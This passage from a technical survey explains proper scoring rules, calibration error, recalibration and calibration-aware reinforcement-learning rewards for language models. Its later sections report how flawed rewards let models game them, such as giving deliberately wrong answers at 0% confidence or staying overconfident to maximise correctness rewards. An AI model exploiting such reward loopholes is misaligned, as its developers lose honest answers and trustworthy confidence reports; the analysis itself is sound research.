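The second person gave more probability to what happened but has the worse Brier and spherical scores, because they put all the remaining probability on one wrong outcome. MacKay finds this "rather unfair". That objection favors log loss, which Waghmare and Ziegel show is essentially the only differentiable proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. But Gneiting and Raftery consider it debatable whether a score should ignore the probabilities of the other outcomes. People who act on a forecast often use those probabilities too, as a doctor does when deciding which tests to order.

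The Brier score is a sensible default for most evaluations because it is bounded and easy to convert into a cost. Log loss is better when the difference between probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters. Reporting both takes little extra work, and if one model does better on both, the choice of score hardly matters.

### Forecasts with thousands of classes

Resin's *probabilistic top lists*, in which a forecaster names only the $k$ most probable classes, make the Brier score practical when there are too many classes to list. If there are $m$ classes and the listed probabilities are $t_1,\dots,t_k$, each unlisted class gets

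$$\pi = \frac{1-\sum_j t_j}{m-k}.$$

The scorer then applies the multi-class Brier score to the completed forecast.

Take five classes with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. A list with only the first class leaves 0.5 to share among four others, so each gets 0.125. The Brier score is 0.3125 if the first class occurs and 1.0625 if any other does, which averages 0.6875. Resin calculates the expected scores for longer lists too. (The paper prints slightly different probabilities for this example, but its scores match the ones given here.)

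| Report | Expected Brier score (multi-class) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| First class only, as a bare label | 1.000 | infinite |
| First class with its probability | 0.688 | 1.386 |
| First two classes with their probabilities | 0.587 | 1.053 |
| All five probabilities | 0.586 | 1.046 |

A bare label counts as a forecast of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Its Brier score is 0 when the label is right. When it is wrong, the score is 1 for the named class plus 1 for the class that occurred. The average is therefore

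$$2 \times (1-\text{accuracy}),$$

or twice the error rate. Accuracy is thus a special case of the Brier score, in which the scorer treats the classifier as certain of every label.

Lengthening an honest list never worsens its expected score, but very long lists gain little under the Brier score. If the unlisted probability $\alpha$ is smaller than every listed probability, the list's Brier score is worse than the full forecast's by less than a fraction $\alpha$, whereas log loss has no such limit.

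The scorer has to check that no listed class has a lower probability than those assigned to the unlisted classes. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and someone lists the first class at 0.5 and the last at 0.1. The other two classes then get 0.2 each, so the completed forecast is exactly right and scores better than an honest list of the top two. Resin drops any class that fails this check from the list and adds a penalty.

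### Why calibration error cannot replace a proper score

Many papers report *expected calibration error* (ECE) next to accuracy, which seems to cover both labels and probabilities. To calculate it, one sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar q_b - f_b\right|.$$

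Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar q_b$ is their average forecast, and $f_b$ is the fraction of them in which the event happened. With more than two classes, people usually apply this formula only to the top probability, which measures confidence calibration. The calibration error in the Brier decomposition squares the gaps between $\bar q_b$ and $f_b$ instead.

If the event happens in 30% of the test cases, a model that reports 30% for every case has an ECE of zero. Replacing any model's forecasts with their average never raises its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when the bins merge. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves the same for the other calibration measures then in use.

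A model that reports every patient's true risk exactly can even have a worse ECE than this constant forecast. Suppose 1,000 patients have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten equal bins, the exact model has 100 patients in each bin, and chance alone makes the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts, so its expected ECE is about 0.03. A model that reports 50% for everyone has all its patients in one bin, so chance matters less and its expected ECE is about 0.01. The Brier score, for which lower is also better, favors the exact model, with an expected score of 0.167 compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

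ECE also depends on the number of bins. With 100 bins instead of ten, the perfect model's expected ECE rises to about 0.1. Wide bins, on the other hand, can hide errors. Forecaster D in the relapse example, who swapped the numbers for the two groups of patients, has an ECE of 0.35 with ten bins. With two bins divided at one half, the ECE is zero, because all the forecasts fall in one bin and their average matches the observed frequency.

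Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and recalibrated each saved version. Among versions of one network, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality.

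Both papers repair the measure by squaring the total error in each bin and not dividing by the size of the bin:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}(q_i-y_i)\Big)^2.$$

If the outcomes are independent, the expected value is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}(q_i-p_i)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first term is zero when the reports are honest, and the second doesn't depend on them, so honest reports always get the best expected value. Hartline and colleagues also avoid having to choose bins by using two bins and averaging over every possible boundary between them.

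Lu and colleagues show that, for calibrated models on a random sample, $n$ times the repaired measure has the same expected value as a proper score. For the 1,000 patients, this expected value would be 0.167 for the honest model and 0.25 for the constant one, the same as their Brier scores. The repaired measure ranks the two models correctly here because it matches an existing score.

ECE is still useful for checking whether a model needs recalibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, sensibly reports the Brier score and log loss as its main results and ECE as a secondary diagnostic, so that a constant forecast can't look strong just because its ECE is low.

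### Recalibrating a finished model

*Temperature scaling* adjusts all of a model's forecasts with one number, $\beta$. It raises every probability to the power $\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j q_j^{\beta}}.$$

A $\beta$ below 1 makes forecasts less confident, and a $\beta$ above 1 makes them more confident. With $\beta = 0.5$, the iris forecast of 70/10/20 becomes about 52/20/28. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes the top class or the accuracy.

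With two classes, this also means a forecast can't cross one half, even when it should. A single number can't correct every pattern of errors. One of the screening models gave a forecast of 6% for people whose risk was 2%, and a correct 30% for the others. A $\beta$ of 1.41 would correct the first group's forecast but lower the second group's to 23%.

*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits a step function that never falls as the original forecast rises. Suppose 50 cases with a forecast of 0.4 had 25 events, while 50 cases with a forecast of 0.6 had only 15. The group with the higher forecast had the lower event frequency, so the method pools the two groups and gives all 100 cases a probability of 0.4. This changes the second group's label from "event" to "no event".

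Isotonic regression can change the top class, and therefore the accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that it has no straightforward version for more than two classes, so people typically recalibrate each class separately and rescale. This can also change the order of the classes. Some software offers a variant that preserves accuracy.

Both methods need data that the model didn't see in training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes how deep networks typically learn to separate their training cases almost perfectly, so near-certain forecasts are correct on those cases but overconfident on new ones. Recalibrating on the training data would therefore correct little of this overconfidence. The final evaluation needs a third set of cases, because the adjusted probabilities will fit the recalibration data better than they fit new data.

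### Judging by accuracy and repairing the probabilities later

Recalibration offers a defence of accuracy. If probabilities are easy to repair, perhaps one should pick the most accurate model and repair it afterwards.

Consider two models that predict the same yes-or-no event. Model X is right 80% of the time and always gives its label a probability of 0.99. Model Y is right 78% of the time and always says 0.78. Both are right equally often whichever label they give. Their Brier scores are

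$$\text{X: } 0.8\times0.01^2+0.2\times0.99^2=0.196,\qquad \text{Y: } 0.78\times0.22^2+0.22\times0.78^2=0.172.$$

Y wins, although X is more accurate. But temperature scaling with $\beta = 0.30$ turns X's 0.99 into 0.80, and X then wins on every measure except ECE, where the two tie:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, always 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.19 |
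| Y, always 0.78 | 78% | 0.172 | 0.527 | 0 |
| X, recalibrated to 0.80 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 |

Someone who rejected X because of its original Brier score would have chosen the worse model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a similar real case, except that the more accurate network was underconfident. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's ECE fell to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's fell to 0.021.

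The defence works for X and Y because each has only one level of confidence. A model that is right with probability $a$ and always reports confidence $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which falls, and so improves, as $a$ rises above one half. Accuracy and the recalibrated Brier score must therefore rank such models in the same order.

#### Poor resolution

Now add a model Z that is right 78% of the time, like Y, but knows which cases are hard. It says 0.96 on half of them and 0.60 on the other half, and both numbers are correct. Its Brier score is

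$$\tfrac12(0.96\times0.04)+\tfrac12(0.60\times0.40)=0.139,$$

which beats the recalibrated X. A clinic could send Z's uncertain half to a specialist, whereas X gives no hint about which cases to send. Recalibration can't give X this extra resolution.

To test how much this matters in practice, Berta and colleagues trained three kinds of model on tabular data and used various measures to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. On the larger data sets, choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. Their alternative, which keeps the good part of the defence, is to recalibrate every candidate first and then choose by log loss. This would pick Z over X, and X over Y.

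#### Shifted populations

Recalibration fits the model to one population. If the recalibrated X is used at another hospital, where it is right only 65% of the time but still outputs 0.80, its Brier score is 0.25, the same score it would get by predicting 0.50 for everyone.

Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration on artificially damaged photographs. It helped when the damage was mild. At the two most severe levels, every recalibration method they tried worsened the EVA network's calibration, and temperature scaling raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034.

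*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature scaling couldn't make up for shifts such as cloud in 16 networks that process satellite images. Users might not notice such a failure, since none of the 152 papers on satellite-image models it reviewed reported a calibration measure.

Good calibration on the original test set is weak evidence of good calibration on a different population. Checking a deployed model's calibration therefore requires new outcomes from the setting where people use it.

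#### Little data

Recalibrating X requires estimating only its success rate. With $n$ held-out cases, the error in that estimate adds about $0.16/n$ to X's expected Brier score. X's advantage over Y is 0.0116, so 14 cases are enough for X to keep some of that advantage on average.

If isotonic regression fits 20 separate levels, each based on a twentieth of the cases, it would need roughly 20 times as many cases to estimate each level as precisely as a single number fitted to all of them. Also, if none of the held-out cases with the lowest forecasts had the event, isotonic regression gives such cases a probability of zero, and one later event among them makes the log loss infinite. With only a few hundred held-out cases, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, is usually the safer choice.

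### Comparing two models on the same cases

A difference in average score may be due to chance. As with accuracy, the standard error comes from the differences between the two models on each case. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in loss and the cases are independent, the standard error of the mean difference is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the mean difference is more than about two standard errors from zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

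Here is the calculation for Y and the recalibrated X, with an assumed pattern of overlap:

| Outcome | Share of cases | Y's Brier score minus X's |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 0.0084 |
| Only X right | 10% | 0.5684 |
| Only Y right | 8% | −0.5916 |
| Both wrong | 12% | −0.0316 |

The mean difference is 0.0116 and the standard deviation is 0.246. On 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0078, so X's expected lead is only 1.5 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take about 1,800 cases. Testing the models on separate sets would take about 3,300 cases per model, because some sets would be harder than others.

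For yes-or-no events, MacKay shows that the standard error of the difference between two models' Brier scores on $n$ cases is at most $\delta/\sqrt n$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. This bound doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an evaluator can estimate how many cases to label before labelling any. If forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error on 100 cases is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky".

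The formula fails if the cases aren't independent. Ten scans of one patient carry less information than scans of ten patients, so one should average the differences within each patient first and then treat patients as the cases.

### Skill scores and prizes

A *skill score* expresses a result relative to a reference forecast, such as always reporting the long-run frequency. For the Brier score it is

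$$1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}.$$

A skill score gives a perfect forecast 1 and a forecast that only matches the reference 0. This is easier to read than a raw Brier score, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This happens because the outcomes affect the denominator as well as the numerator.

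The effect is extreme with a single case. Suppose the reference forecast is 0.1 and the forecaster believes 0.3. The reference has a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same squared error lowers the skill score 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. An honest report of 0.3 has an expected skill score of −5.5, while a report of 0.005 has an expected skill score of +0.63.

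Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by Murphy that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A skill score for one large test set therefore offers little reward for hedging, but an average of skill scores from many small hospitals can still reward it. If the reference forecast is always 50%, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so the skill score stays proper. On a shared test set, skill scores rank models in the same order as Brier scores, so an evaluator can choose a model by its Brier score and report the skill score as a summary.

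Prizes can cause the same problem. MacKay notes that a reward that isn't proportional to a proper score generally doesn't favour honesty. In a winner-takes-all tournament, someone in second place who thinks an outcome is 55% likely might report 100%, because an honest forecast is unlikely to close the gap. He advises collecting all forecasts before anyone knows who is ahead.

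## Training and selecting models when accuracy is the target

A suitable metric at the final evaluation can show that a model's probabilities are poor, but those probabilities come from choices that developers made earlier. Accuracy causes a different problem depending on whether developers use it as the loss that training is meant to reduce, the rule for choosing between versions of a model, or the reward when a language model learns by trial and error.

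### Accuracy as a loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is the error rate, this calculation almost never gives a direction. A tiny change in the parameters changes the probabilities a little, but it changes no predicted label unless some case is almost exactly tied. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, even for a network that gets most cases wrong.

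Developers therefore train on a substitute. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, call it a *surrogate loss* and give log loss as an example. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question with a score $z$, where a positive score means "yes". To use log loss, one converts the score to a probability, $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the true chance of "yes" is $p$, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to $z$ is

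$$q - p.$$

Training therefore keeps moving the score until the reported probability equals the true one.

*Hinge loss*, which support vector machines use, also has a useful slope but a different target. Write $y=1$ for "yes" and $y=-1$ for "no". The loss is $\max(0,\,1-yz)$, so a case costs nothing once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

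$$1-(2p-1)z.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the expected loss falls as $z$ rises to 1. Beyond 1, the loss on "yes" cases stops falling while the loss on "no" cases keeps growing, so the expected loss rises. The best score is therefore 1 for every $p$ above one half and, by the same argument, −1 for every $p$ below it.

| True chance | Best score under log loss | Probability it gives | Best score under hinge loss |
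|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.30 | −1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1 |

When one of two classes has probability $p$, the lowest expected hinge loss is $2\min(p,1-p)$, twice the lowest possible error rate. Hinge loss provides a usable gradient for training, but a model that minimises it exactly has learned only which class is more likely.

As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, a support vector machine's scores are distances from the boundary between the classes, not probabilities. People often convert them to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve, a method called Platt scaling. This can work because real support vector machines are usually too simple to give every case its ideal score, and the remaining variation in the scores carries some information about the probabilities. Platt scaling would fail with an ideal fit, because the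 relapse patients with risks of 0.60 and 0.95 would all get a score of 1, and the best any curve could do is give them all their average risk of 0.775.

A small change to log loss can also stop it from rewarding honest probabilities. PolyLoss, one of the three losses that Apicella and colleagues train with, adds one minus the probability of the true class to log loss. With two classes, this extra term is one minus the linear score, which favours exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 0.7 minimises expected PolyLoss by reporting about 0.77.

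### When a proper loss yields calibration

Under a strictly proper loss such as log loss, the true probabilities have a lower expected loss than any other forecast. A model trained on log loss can still be miscalibrated, because a real model can produce only some forecasts and the true probabilities may not be among them.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample with a single measurement, $x$, in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Half the cases are "no", with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of "yes" is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is roughly $1/(1+e^{-1.45x})$, which gives a probability of 79% at $x=0.9$, where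 the true chance is 50%.

Logistic regression could also have reported 50% for every case, which would have been perfectly calibrated. But that forecast has an average log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities. The loss prefers the curve because its resolution is worth more than its miscalibration costs. (Recalibration would repair the curve completely here, since each forecast corresponds to one value of $x$.)

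The same paper proves a condition that does guarantee calibration. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its finished forecasts would lower its expected loss. There is also an approximate version. Let $s$ be the largest average value of $(y-q)\,h(q)$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and $h$ can be any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than $q$ does. This is a measure of miscalibration. Let $g$ be the most that one can cut the expected Brier score by adding a correction to each forecast, where the correction also changes no faster than $q$. Then

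$$s^2 \le g \le 2s.$$

Forecaster C in the relapse example is at the lower limit. C overstates the risk by $s = 0.215$, and recalibration would save exactly $s^2$.

So whether training produces calibration depends on whether the model could have made the adjustment itself. A decision tree can do this by changing the number at the end of each branch. A deep network can come close by adding a layer or two, but logistic regression can't. Błasiok and colleagues also show that if training minimises the Brier score plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of complexity, and every smooth adjustment adds at most one unit, then $s$ is at most $\sqrt\lambda$. A penalty of 0.0001 would keep $s$ to at most 0.01.

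The condition has to hold for new cases as well as the training data. Older image classifiers nearly memorized their small training sets, so a low training loss did not show that their loss on new images was as low as it could be. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that many recent networks are calibrated because they train on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide. They offer this as a heuristic explanation, and fine-tuning is an obvious exception because it usually involves several passes over a small data set. Berta and colleagues cite recent studies in which fine-tuning made well-calibrated models lose their calibration.

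### Choosing a version by accuracy

During training, developers save versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, often one after each pass through the data (an *epoch*). They test these on held-out validation data and keep the best. Even developers who train on log loss may choose by accuracy, and the most accurate checkpoint may not have the lowest log loss.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example, a 110-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. After epoch 250, its log loss on test images began to rise while its error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Anyone selecting by accuracy would have kept a late checkpoint with worse probabilities. The log loss probably rose because the network had fitted its training images almost perfectly and was becoming overconfident on new ones.

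"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared older and newer networks. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an expected calibration error of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though the researchers said they couldn't claim a causal link. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's calibration error to 1.26%, so most of the miscalibration was easy to correct.

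Guo and colleagues concluded that calibration was getting worse as accuracy improved. This fairly described the image networks of 2017, but people still repeat it as a general rule. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, even after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were still more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Increasing one family's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence of either good or bad calibration.

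#### When selection by accuracy works

Berta and colleagues analyse a simple case in which recalibration can undo any harm from choosing a model by accuracy. Two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their centres, and the model's log odds are a weighted sum of the measurements. The relative sizes of the weights determine both the error rate and the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, which rise and fall together. The overall size of the weights affects only the model's confidence, which temperature scaling can correct.

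In that setting, the most accurate model is also the best one after recalibration. But in practice a developer has only a noisy estimate of accuracy, and models with the same accuracy can differ in resolution, as models Y and Z did. In Berta and colleagues' tests on both image networks and tabular data, choosing the epoch by recalibrated log loss gave a low log loss on new cases more consistently than choosing it by accuracy did.

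A developer who cares only about correct labels may still do better by selecting models on a validation loss than on validation accuracy. Apicella and colleagues compared selection criteria on 26 tabular data sets and two image data sets, and found that none was best in every case. When training ran to its planned end, choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy often worked as well as or better than choosing by a validation loss. When the criterion was also used to decide when to stop training, accuracy could do considerably worse.

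The stopping rule may explain this. Training ended after 20 epochs without a strict improvement. For a data set of 1,000 cases, the procedure left about 135 for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.7 percentage points. A network could improve its probabilities for 20 epochs without changing enough labels to beat its previous best accuracy, and the rule would stop training just before the labels began to change. Anyone who still wants to select by accuracy should at least let training finish first. The study didn't measure calibration, so it doesn't support selecting by accuracy when the probabilities matter.

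### Correctness as a reward

Many language models that reason before answering are trained with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several answers and a program checks them, usually giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. With 1-or-0 rewards, the average reward is the model's accuracy.

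This accuracy is not flat, because the model draws its answer at random instead of always giving the likeliest one. Let $q_k$ be the probability with which the model gives answer $k$, and let $p_k$ be the chance that this answer is right, across questions that the model can't tell apart. The expected reward is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k.$$

This is linear in the model's probabilities. If the first of two possible answers is correct with probability $p=0.7$ and the model gives it probability $q$, the expected accuracy is $0.3+0.4q$, which is the linear score again. Sampling gives training a slope to follow by making a target that ignored the probabilities depend on them. But the slope is still 0.4 when $q$ reaches 0.7, so the target rewards overconfidence and training keeps raising $q$ towards 1.

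*SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that returns a probability for each option, makes the same observation and fixes it by subtracting the probability of the chosen answer from the reward. A correct answer to which the model gave 0.9 then earns only 0.1, and a wrong one costs 0.9. To see why this works, treat the subtracted number as a constant and average over the sampled answers. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

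$$\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\nabla q_k,$$

where $\nabla q_k$ is the direction in which $q_k$ increases fastest. This is the direction that reduces $\tfrac12\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2$, half the excess Brier score, and the push disappears when $q=p$. In three training runs, this reward gave accuracies of 71.6% to 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for ordinary supervised training. Its calibration error was lower in every run, for example 0.071 against 0.100 in the second.

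Language models that write free text usually express confidence in another way, by adding a statement such as "90% sure" to the answer. A correctness reward does not depend on this number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) says that nothing in the objective "pushes a confident error down". The reward therefore drives the model's probability of giving a particular answer towards 0 or 1, while the stated confidence depends on whatever else shaped the model.

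### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and score both. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.25 at 0.5.

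As shown earlier, adding the Brier score to accuracy, with any positive weight, makes an honest forecast the only optimal one. That result isn't enough here, because the model's answer also determines the event it forecasts, which is that the answer is right. The model might give an answer that is easy to forecast instead of a good one. For example, an answer that is sure to be wrong gets a perfect Brier score if the model gives it 0% confidence.

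Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Without the correctness reward, the expected value would be $-p(1-p)$, and the model would score higher by giving an answer it knew was wrong, with zero confidence, than by giving any answer it was unsure of.

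Replacing the Brier term with log loss brings the problem back:

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier term | Brier term alone | Correctness plus log term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the log term, a wrong answer given 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given 50% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.19. A real attempt with honestly stated confidence therefore does better than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

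Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the losses for reporting $p$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A correctness reward of size $\lambda$ favours likelier answers at every level of confidence exactly when

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda \quad\text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $1-2p$, so a reward of 1 is just enough. A reward of 0.5 would make a deliberate error better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. For log loss, the left side grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no reward is large enough. But if the scorer limits confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, the left side can't exceed 6.9, and a correctness reward of 7 would be large enough.

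The RLCR reward also measures how much users gain by relying on a model's stated confidence. Suppose a user uses an answer only if its stated confidence is at least $t$, gaining $1-t$ if it is right and losing $t$ if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the RLCR reward is twice the average gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This is the language-model version of the result that the Brier score is twice the average regret.

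#### What the experiments found

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

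| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

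The model trained with the correctness reward was wrong 37% of the time, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would get the same two scores. RLCR removed nearly all of this miscalibration but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

However, most of the improvement in the Brier score on HotpotQA came from getting the average confidence right. Reporting 63% for every answer would have cut the first model's score from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR's clearest advantage over the alternatives is on the other question sets, where the second model's judgements carried over less well, but even there the averages include failures. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, RLCR was right 12% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.24. It would have scored 0.11 by always reporting 12%.

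On mathematics problems, training with RLCR gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward, and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model did as well as RLCR on calibration error and slightly better on the Brier score, but it requires training and running another large model.

Further tests suggest that the reward itself made the difference. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. As predicted, training on the Brier term alone led to empty or trivial answers, 0% confidence and zero accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) finds a similar flaw in a reward that compares a model's sampled answers with each other. If only one of the samples is correct, it agrees with none of the rest, so the calibration reward by itself makes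 the correct answer less likely.

The log term failed in one experiment but not in another. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the log term it soon did this for nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34% under the Brier term. On HotpotQA the log version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. One difference is that the toy task's instructions mentioned the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover this option without being told. Training may never reach a reward's bad optimum, but a developer can't count on that.

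#### Repeats and rivals

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. For OLMo-2-7B, calibration error was 0.38 with the correctness reward and 0.09 with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy fell by less than a point for both models.

Another group had little success with a similar reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to use it to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning and conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setting.

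*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a plausible cause: the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. Suppose it is right 75% of the time and every sample states a confidence between 0.91 and 0.93. The expected reward is only 0.007 higher at 0.91 than at 0.93. At 0.92, the reward for a right answer is 1.84 higher than for a wrong one, a difference over 250 times as large, so luck in the answers can easily hide the effect of the stated confidence. Under a proper score, 0.75 is the best confidence to report, but a model that never reports a value near 0.75 gets very little feedback that would move it there.

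Some rival methods avoid this search. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with a confidence output that training can adjust directly, as in an ordinary classifier, so the slope of the Brier score shows which way to adjust it even if the model has never produced the right value. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses supervised training to teach the model to state a confidence derived from its internal activity. Applied to the same model whose stated confidence reinforcement learning had failed to change, this method reduced calibration error to 0.031 on the kind of questions used in training. Before relying on an RLCR-style reward, a developer should sample some answers and check how much the stated confidence varies. If nearly every answer comes with a confidence above 0.9, the model probably needs supervised examples of lower confidence first.

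## Grading language models that may decline to answer

A language model can also express uncertainty without stating a probability, by replying "I don't know". This *abstention* lowers the model's expected accuracy even when it is honest, whereas stating low confidence has no effect. An answer gets the same score whether the model adds "30% sure" or "99% sure". But if the model declines to answer, it scores zero, as it would for a wrong answer, and gives up its 30% chance of being right.

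### Why guessing always pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. Suppose there are $m$ plausible answers and at least one of them is right. The model may have no idea which, but its probabilities must satisfy

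$$\sum_{r} \Pr(r \text{ is right}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{some } r \text{ is right}) = 1.$$

If one of $m$ possible answers is correct, at least one of them has a probability of $1/m$ or more. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works. Adding a search engine doesn't change the result, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

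The gain from guessing can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. A blind guess on a four-option question scores a quarter of a point on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, such as the widely used MMLU, where random guessing beats abstention whatever the model knows. On open questions, guessing helps if the model has at least some information about the answer.

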